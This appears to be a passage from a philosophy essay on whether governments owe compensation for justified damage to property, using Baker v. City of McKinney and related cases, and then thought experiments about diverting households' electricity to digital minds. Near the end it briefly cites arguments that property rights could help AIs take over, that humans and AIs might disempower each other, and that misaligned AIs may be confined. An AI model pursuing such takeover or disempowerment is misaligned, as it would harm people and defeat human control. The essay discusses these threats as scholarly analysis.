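American courts are still divided about whether the government must compensate owners for damage it was justified in causing. In July 2020 an armed fugitive held a fifteen-year-old girl hostage in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. Baker's daughter gave the police a key, a garage-door opener and the code to the back gate, according to Reason magazine's *A SWAT Team Destroyed an Innocent Woman's Home* (2026). The officers instead smashed windows, drove an armoured vehicle through the fence and used explosives on the garage door. Baker never claimed that they had acted wrongly, and she agreed that the damage was necessary. She only wanted the city to pay for it. In 2022 a jury decided that $59,656.59 would compensate her.

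The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed Baker's award. It held that the amendment has an exception for property that officers must damage or destroy in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. In *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2024), two Fifth Circuit judges who wanted the full court to rehear the case objected that this exception was novel. They quoted the Supreme Court's 1960 statement that the amendment is meant to stop governments from making a few people bear burdens that the whole public should share. The Supreme Court declined to hear Baker's appeal.

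Baker then sought the same money under the Texas constitution, which requires compensation for property "taken, damaged, or destroyed" for public use. She won again, and the Fifth Circuit upheld her award on 22 May 2026 in *Baker v. City of McKinney*. The court followed *Steele v. City of Houston*, a 1980 Texas Supreme Court decision about a house that police had destroyed while trying to recapture three escaped convicts. The Texas court did not find that the police had acted wrongly, but it held that innocent owners were still entitled to compensation. The 2026 ruling entitles Baker to the full $59,656.59 from the city, almost six years after the raid.

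Other owners have had less success under the federal constitution. On 19 October 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear two more cases about whether police action is exempt from the duty to compensate (Buehler, *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split*, 2026). One was brought by Carlos Pena, the owner of a Los Angeles print shop in which a fugitive had barricaded himself. In *Pena v. City of Los Angeles*, the appeals court ruled against him, holding that destroying property when public safety requires it is "exempt from the scope" of the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of compensation. The other concerned Amy Hadley, whose Indiana home the police had searched by mistake. Her lawyers plan to continue in state court, according to the radio station WVPE's *Supreme Court* (2026).

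The Court does not endorse a lower court's decision by refusing to hear an appeal. On the same day, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, commented on another case the Court had turned down, about Chicago's seizure of cars over unpaid parking tickets. She urged lower courts to define any exemption for police powers narrowly and to explain where it comes from, as CBS News' *Supreme Court won't take up Chicago parking ticket lawsuit* reported.

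Pena's lawyers argued that the constitutional promise of compensation already assumes that the government has a good reason for acting, as Reason's *Innocent Property Owners Deserve 'Just Compensation' When Cops Wreck Their Homes* (2026) recounts. Judges who refuse compensation seem to assume that it would be unfair to "penalize" a government for acting with good reason, but a justification for causing a loss does not show who should bear it. Infringement theorists have always said this about the hiker, and a specificationist who believes in a right to payment can agree.

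Baker's case also shows how little we can infer about moral duties from a single legal result. For the same police damage to her house, she was entitled to nothing under one constitution and to $59,656.59 under another. What the city morally owed her can't have depended on which constitution her lawyers cited.

We can also explain the debt by arguing that the public should share such burdens, without first deciding whether the police infringed Baker's right. In a city of 200,000 people, each person, including Baker, would pay about 30 cents. Spafford's equal sharing is much more attractive here than in the hiker's case, because the police were acting on behalf of everyone in the city. It seemed absurd when it made a distant accountant pay for the hiker's fire.

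### Schauer's puzzle

Schauer asks why the state normally pays landowners whose land it takes but not speakers whom it rightfully silences. It also pays nothing to people whom it rightfully denies equal treatment. The University of Michigan Law School rejected Barbara Grutter under a policy that favoured some other applicants because of their race. In 2003 the Supreme Court upheld the policy, finding that the interest in diversity was strong enough to override her right to equal protection, and nobody suggested that Michigan owed her anything. The Court ruled against such policies in 2023, but the puzzle does not depend on whether the earlier decision was correct.

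Schauer rejects the idea that the law compensates people for lost property because land is easier to price than free speech. Courts already award money when governments wrongfully violate other rights. He also describes a case in which a newspaper published a false and negligent report about a public official, and a jury valued the harm at $22,000. The official got nothing, because the Supreme Court protects newspapers that make honest mistakes about officials. Making the newspaper pay might have discouraged useful reporting, but that does not explain why the public, which benefits from a free press, could not have paid him instead.

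Another explanation is that property is special. Schauer notes that the Supreme Court once described the Fifth Amendment as placing a condition on the government's power to take property, not as prohibiting the taking. On that reading, the landowner never had a right to keep the highway off her field, only a right to be paid for the land, much like Gaus's liability-right.

Surocco and Baker make this explanation less convincing, because both lost property.

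| What the government did | Did it acquire something it wanted to use? | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Took a field for a highway | Yes | Yes |
| Blew up Surocco's house | No | None |
| Damaged Baker's house | No | None under the US Constitution, $59,656.59 under the Texas constitution |
| Silenced a speaker to prevent violence | No | None |
| Rejected Grutter's application | No | None |

In these examples, the government reliably pays only when it acquires something it wants to use. Its payment for the field then looks like the price in a forced sale, and a price is no better evidence of an infringed right than the driver's debt at the petrol station. But the Texas rule does not fit this pattern, since the city had no use for Baker's broken windows. The pattern also seems unfair, because someone who loses $60,000 when the police wreck her house has as good a complaint as a neighbour who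 loses $60,000 worth of land to a road.

### A right to a good reason

Schauer suggests that we may have misunderstood what rights like free speech are. On his "heightened justification" account, a right to speak is a right that the state have a stronger reason for stopping you than it would otherwise need, rather than an entitlement to speak. A city may close a street to cars to make traffic flow slightly better, but it needs a much better reason to ban a political rally there. A real danger of mass violence is such a reason. If the city bans the rally on that ground, the speaker has still received everything her right entitled her to, so the city owes her nothing for the ban.

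Schauer compares this to a criminal trial. A defendant has a right not to be punished without proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but he has no right to go free.

Schauer does not endorse this account outright. He thinks governments might instead have to start compensating people whose rights they justifiably override, and he does not claim that either answer is much better.

His account is a form of specificationism. A right that the state not silence you without a sufficiently strong reason has an exception built in, so the state doesn't infringe it when it has such a reason. Yet earlier in the same article he argues against specified rights, objecting among other things that general rights adapt better to circumstances nobody foresaw.

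The exception has some advantages over those already considered. It is short, and it is less empty than an exception for whatever is just, because it requires officials to look for a stronger reason than usual. But it does not specify how strong the reason must be, so they face the same difficulty as someone who uses Thomson's account.

The account fits the cabin case poorly. If the owner has only a right that nobody enter without an especially good reason, the hiker respects her right completely and owes her nothing. Schauer admits that his account does not fit the practice of paying for land. It doesn't fit the Duluth case or section 904 very well either. He could add a separate right to payment for property, but that would again raise the question of why property is special.

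The comparison with criminal trials also raises a problem. Suppose a jury convicts an innocent man on evidence that seems to put his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and ten years later somebody else confesses. The court gave him all the proof he was entitled to, but few people would say he had lost nothing. One could say he had a further right not to be punished if he was innocent, but then a speaker who has done nothing wrong might have a further right too. The city may therefore owe her something even if it had a good reason.

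The account also doesn't explain why the city should even tell the speaker its reason. Schauer introduces it by suggesting that people who lose a right deserve at least an explanation. But he uses "justification" to mean the reasons that actually support a decision, whether or not anyone states them. So on this account, a city that had an excellent reason to silence the speaker would have fully respected her right even if it never told her the reason. Specificationists can do better by saying that anyone who relies on an exception to a person's right must answer to that person for doing so.

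Infringement theorists can say that the speaker kept her right and that the city owes her something, though not necessarily money. Schauer himself says that sending ten dollars to a host whose party you missed could be insulting, but asking how you can make it up to her would not be. The city could offer the speaker a hall the following week, with enough police to protect her. If it could easily do this and refused because its original order had been lawful, most people would think it had treated her badly, even if no court would order it to do more. A specificationist could agree, because the danger justified silencing her only on that evening.

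## When human entitlements give way to the interests of digital minds

In the cases so far, one person's property or speech gave way to the interests of other humans. If people ever create digital minds, human entitlements may have to give way to the interests of those minds too. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats such minds as largely hypothetical for now. It says current AI systems could matter morally only if most mainstream theories of morality or cognition are wrong, or if the systems meet those theories' requirements in some non-obvious way.

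### Why digital minds might have very strong claims

Robert Nozick challenged utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more from each sacrifice than other people lose that utilitarians would apparently have to let it consume everyone. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that engineers might one day build such beings. They think the name "utility monster" is insulting, so they use "super-beneficiary" for a being that gains far more well-being than a human does from the same resources.

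A super-beneficiary differs from a super-patient, whose interests count for more than a human's because it has a higher moral status. It is controversial whether anything could have a higher moral status than a human. The argument about super-beneficiaries needs only the assumption that some digital minds would have at least the same moral status as humans.

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways digital minds might get more out of resources than humans do. The simplest are that software is easy to copy and may need few resources to run. Suppose the energy one human needs for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. The same energy could then support either one month of human life or 120 months of digital life.

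A digital mind might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. It might have more pleasure in that time, because its designers could leave out boredom and satiety. They might even be able to make its pleasures more intense than any human's, because they would not have to copy the balance of pain and pleasure that evolution gave us. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much.

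Other ways depend on what well-being is. If it is getting what you want, designers could make a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or one whose desires are stronger than ours. If it consists of goods such as friendship and achievement, a digital mind might have more of those than we do. The most efficient size for a mind may also be much larger or smaller than a human's. Some items on the list matter only on certain theories of well-being, but low living costs matter on nearly all of them.

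A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this list fails to distinguish two kinds of outweighing. A super-beneficiary is an individual who is better than any human at turning resources into well-being. Copying a mind a million times creates more minds, but it doesn't make any of them better at this. A utilitarian can ignore the difference because she adds up everyone's well-being, but it matters a great deal to someone like Thomson, who denies that small gains to many people can add up to a justification.

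Shulman and Bostrom don't think people can avoid the problem by rejecting utilitarianism. They accept that many deontologists think people need not give their belongings to whoever would gain most from them, and may not give away anyone else's. But governments hand out aid too. Suppose a state divides $1 billion a year equally among 100,000 humans, who get $10,000 each. If 9.9 million digital minds join them, everyone gets $100, which might be enough for a digital mind to live on but not for a human. If the state instead sends the money where it would sustain the most life, nearly all of it goes to the digital minds.

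The state could prevent this by favouring humans, or by limiting how many minds people may create. Favouring humans over minds of equal status and greater need would be hard to justify. States favour their own citizens over foreigners, but digital minds who work as our advisers and administrators might be closer to us than distant foreigners are. If digital minds could vote and formed a large majority, they could change property rules.

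### Sharing resources with super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To a utilitarian, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that to an ordinary human it may be more than 90 per cent as good as the first, because digital minds could make the world so much richer. If digital minds multiplied the world's resources a million times, 0.01 per cent would be a hundred times what humans have today.

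In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, a later list of tentative proposals, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest some minimum shares for humans. They think the case is strongest for giving everyone at least a fantastically good life. They find the case weaker for giving each person a quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, which for eight billion people comes to less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. They find it weaker still for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent.

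Shulman and Bostrom defend keeping human property rights as a practical compromise that avoids conflict and allows for the possibility that our moral views are wrong, whether or not it is ideal in fundamental moral theory. They also ask whether designers may give new minds a wish to respect human property. Many people would be troubled by genetically engineering a child to have such a wish, but programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences.

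A compromise would also have to last. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars and expropriations happened as often as they have in the past, but at the speed of digital life, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them in one lifetime.

### The reserved electricity

Most of these examples concern aid or resources that no human owns yet. A right matters more when somebody already has what digital minds need. Suppose 10,000 households have each prepaid for a reserved supply of electricity for the winter. In January, the public authority that runs the grid diverts part of that supply to a data centre where 100,000 digital minds live. Each household has to spend an extra $500 on replacement power. Nobody goes cold, but the households lose $5 million in total.

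Whether the authority may divert the power is a separate question from who should bear the $5 million if it may. Thomson, Shafer-Landau and Liberto developed their views for disputes among humans, and none of them has endorsed the verdicts below, which are inferred from those views.

The authority is the obvious candidate to pay, like the government in Schauer's highway example, because it chose to divert the power and wants to use it. But if it serves only these 10,000 households and raises the money from their bills, each household pays $500 to receive $500. If it serves a million households, it can raise the same total by charging each of them $5.

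The digital minds might pay the compensation themselves, since they benefit. But *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (2026) points out that current law generally treats AI systems as tools, products or services that cannot own anything. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and even sue humans, which could prevent great injustices, but it also warns that some rights could make it easier for them to take over. Salib and Goldstein (2026) think that these private-law rights would make humans safer. They argue that without such rights, humans and AIs would each do best by disempowering or destroying the other, even if that meant heavy losses.

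If the minds could own money and make contracts, they might buy the electricity. A household that sold its reserve for $600 would have no complaint, and no one would have infringed its right. But a mind can gain enormously from electricity without being able to pay for it. Shulman and Bostrom expect that mass copying could push the wages of digital minds down to what they need to keep running, which would leave many of them like the hiker who has no money. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* raises a further worry about ownership, that minds with enough property might one day withhold resources from humans.

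### Minds that would otherwise die

Suppose first that the 100,000 minds will die without the power, and that the data centre can't store them until April. The authority should check that this is true, because software can sometimes stop and start again, and minds that were stored would miss a winter rather than die. Bostrom and Shulman recommend storing the full state of advanced AI systems, where possible, so that someone could revive them later.

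On Thomson's account, the diversion is easy to justify because each household's claim is only as stringent as a $500 loss makes it, while each mind gains its life. The claims persist, though, so the authority ordinarily owes compensation. It may owe less than the full $5 million, since Thomson allows that those who act for a stranger's sake may owe less. If the authority could pay and doesn't, it wrongs the households by withholding the money, but diverting the power was still right.

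A specificationist can say that the households' right never covered power that others need to survive. If she also thinks that people owe compensation only when they have violated a right, she will conclude that nobody owes the households anything for their loss, just as nobody would if a storm had brought down a power line. Shafer-Landau does not have to accept this conclusion, since specificationism alone doesn't settle when people owe compensation.

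He could add a payment condition, giving the households a right that nobody divert their supply, even to save lives, without someone compensating them. The authority then respects their right if it pays. If nobody ever pays, a strict reading implies that it was wrong to save the minds, which is as hard to believe as the same conclusion about the penniless hiker. A separate right to payment avoids this implication, because only the failure to pay violates that right.

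On Liberto's test, an exception belongs inside a right only if it shares the justification for rights. Suppose that rights are justified because they protect the important interests of persons. If the digital minds are persons, their interest in surviving supports an exception inside the households' right, so the authority does not infringe it. If the minds can feel but are not persons, the reason for saving them may instead be compassion. The exception would then fall outside the right, and the authority would infringe it.

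*Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that AI systems that are persons deserve more than sentience alone would give them. That is plausible, but if compensation depends on infringement, Liberto's test also has the strange result that the households get $5 million if the minds are merely sentient and nothing if the minds are persons. Most people would think the minds' status affects whether the authority may take the power, not whether the households should be paid for it. Someone who accepts the test can avoid this result by giving the households a right to payment on some other ground.

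### Minds that would only be happier

Now suppose that the minds are safe and would be much happier with more power. It matters whether many of them each gain a little or one of them gains a lot.

If each of the 100,000 minds would enjoy the winter slightly more, Thomson would say the authority may not divert the power, because no single mind gains enough. If it has diverted the power anyway, it has violated the households' claims, and it should restore the supply and pay for what they have already lost. A specificationist who agrees that the diversion is unjustified will say the same, whether or not her account includes a payment condition, since she thinks people have to make up for violating a right.

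Someone who thinks the total pleasure justifies the diversion will disagree with Thomson about what the authority may do. If he is also a specificationist, he will write an exception for the total pleasure into the households' right, and the households will get nothing unless the exception requires payment. On Liberto's account, if rights protect important individual interests, that exception is not part of the right, because no mind has an important interest in a slightly nicer January. The diversion would then infringe the households' right and, if infringement creates debts, the authority would owe them $5 million.

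Next, suppose that the power goes to a single mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain. In a three-month winter, it would experience 250 years of intense happiness. Thomson's account seems to permit this, because one individual gains enormously and each household loses only $500. Her refusal to add up small pleasures protects humans against many slightly happier minds, but not against one very happy mind.

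An infringement theorist could resist by following Kiesewetter, who thinks a right defeats certain kinds of competing reasons, however weighty. Perhaps a household's right to its electricity always defeats reasons based on somebody else's pleasure, even 250 years of it. A specificationist could reach the same verdict by leaving pleasure out of her exceptions to the right. So whether the authority may help the happy mind depends on what pleasure can justify, not on whether overridden rights persist.

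Nobody is in danger, so the authority also has time to ask. On Thomson's view it ought to seek a release from each household first, and a household may ask for money in return. If the authority takes the power without asking, it is answerable for failing to ask as well as for the $5 million, even if the diversion would otherwise be justified. A specificationist with a payment condition can accept the strict reading more easily here, because no one dies if the power isn't diverted. If nobody will pay for the mind's pleasure, she can say that the authority should have left the power alone.

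A luck egalitarian such as Spafford would also see the case differently. The households didn't choose to be less happy than the mind, so equality is a reason to send resources to them rather than to it. But luck egalitarians disagree about whether equality must hold only across whole lives or also within shorter periods. If the data centre deletes minds a month after creating them, a blissful mind may be better off than the households during that month but much worse off over its whole life.

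### Minds that already had a right to the power

In the last version, the minds own the solar farm that produces the electricity. This assumes that the law has changed, or that they have a moral right that the law ignores. The authority sold their power to the households because of a clerical error, and in January it returns the power to the minds.

The households never had a right to this power against the minds, so returning it did not infringe any such right. But the authority took their money and promised them a supply. On Thomson's account, they have a claim against the authority, like the company whose 100 widgets never arrive, and the authority owes them compensation for at least part of what they lost through its mistake. A specificationist can say that the authority violated their right when it failed to supply what it had sold. Even if the mistake was blameless, the authority may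 still owe compensation. On Liberto's account, a right to property plausibly contains an exception for what already belongs to others, but that exception does not weaken the authority's promise to the households.

So nearly everyone can agree that the authority should pay and that the minds owe nothing. If the authority doesn't pay, the households have a complaint against it, but they can't take the electricity back. The minds may have a claim against the households if the households used the minds' electricity in earlier winters. The households would then be like the woman who cut down an apple tree because of a misleading email, and it would seem harsh to make them bear the whole cost.

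The table shows who would owe the households the $5 million. It leaves out reductions for being blameless or acting on others' behalf, and assumes that compensation for a justified loss is owed only if a right was infringed or there is a payment condition.

| Why the authority diverts the power | Thomson | Specificationism without a payment condition | Specificationism with a payment condition | Liberto, if rights protect persons' important interests |
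|---|---|---|---|---|
| The minds would otherwise die | The authority | Nobody | The authority, or whoever the condition names | Nobody if the minds are persons, otherwise the authority |
| Many minds would be slightly happier | The authority, which acts without justification | Nobody if the total gain justifies it, otherwise the authority | The authority, or whoever the condition names | The authority |
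| One mind would be vastly happier | The authority | Nobody if the gain justifies it, otherwise the authority | The authority, or whoever the condition names | Probably nobody if the mind is a person, otherwise the authority |
| The minds owned the power | The authority, because of its promise | The authority, because of its promise | The authority, because of its promise | The authority, because of its promise |

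### Whether human rights would shrink

A critic might suspect that specificationism would let human rights shrink as digital minds multiply, without anyone else having to pay for it. Suppose that the number of minds in mortal danger doubles every winter. The diversions cost each household $500 in the first winter, $1,000 in the second, $2,000 in the third and $4,000 in the fourth, when its reserve runs out. The household has then lost $7,500 and has no electricity. But if each diversion falls under an exception and there is no payment condition, it has lost nothing that it had a right to, and it still has a right that nobody may ever override.

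Shafer-Landau would say that the households, like the man on the side track, keep the same right and have only had bad luck. That is consistent, but it won't reassure the households, who care about how well the right protects them. On Wellman's version, the right exists only while nobody needs the power in order to survive, so it would be natural to say that the households have lost the right.

The better reply is that infringement theory allows the same four diversions. If the minds' survival is important enough to create an exception, it is also important enough to override a right, so Shafer-Landau can call specificationism "normatively neutral". An infringement theorist who thinks the authority should stop after the second winter must have a reason, and a specificationist can use the same reason to limit the exception.

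The theories can still differ about how much the authority owes. On Thomson's view, it would ordinarily owe each household up to $7,500 by the end. Specificationism could require the same total if it includes a payment condition, but without that condition the household gets nothing. The suspicion is therefore justified against the view that people owe compensation only for violating rights. Some specificationists may hold that view, but specificationism doesn't require it.

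Even a right to compensation may not help the households much, because other considerations can override it too. By the second winter, the authority could keep more minds alive with the $5 million it owes. If it was allowed to take $500 worth of electricity from each household for this purpose, it seems that it should also be allowed to withhold the $500 it owes each of them. An infringement theorist will say the authority still owes the money. But Shulman and Bostrom expect that fast copying could make the demand for transfers effectively insatiable, and then the households might never be paid.

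A strict payment condition would protect the households better, because the authority would have to stop diverting power when it could no longer pay. But the minds would then die for lack of money, which is why the strict condition was hard to believe. A right to payment that applies only once the authority can spare the money avoids this, but the households would wait just as long as they would if the debt were overridden.

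Thomson's account sets some limit, since a claim becomes more stringent as the loss gets worse. Losing $4,000 in a winter is worse for a family than losing $500, and losing its heating would be worse still. However, if a digital mind's life matters as much as a human's, the family's claim might not be stringent enough to prevail until its own members were in danger. The households could lose nearly everything else before then.

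Sometimes the loser will be a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that people may owe compensation to misaligned AIs (roughly, those whose goals conflict with ours) for restricting them to protect the public. They think the case is especially strong if payment can wait until the danger has passed, and they propose storing copies of early systems so they can benefit later. They don't say whether such restrictions infringe a right. But anyone who thinks we would owe an AI something for justifiably confining it should find it hard to deny that the authority owes the households something for justifiably taking their power. The authority could likewise record what each household lost and pay when the minds are safe.

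That won't help if there are always more minds in danger, so it also matters who creates them. A company that wanted cheap electricity could fill a data centre with minds every autumn and leave the authority with no decent alternative in January. It would be wrong to let the minds die, since they would be innocent, but the company would be at fault.

Shulman and Bostrom compare this to a world in which people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Such a society would probably restrict reproduction and might require parents to post a bond large enough to meet their children's needs. If the company had to post $5 million before it created the minds, the authority could save them in January and pay the households out of the bond. Infringement theorists and specificationists could both support this, but they would disagree about whether the money made up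 for an infringed right.
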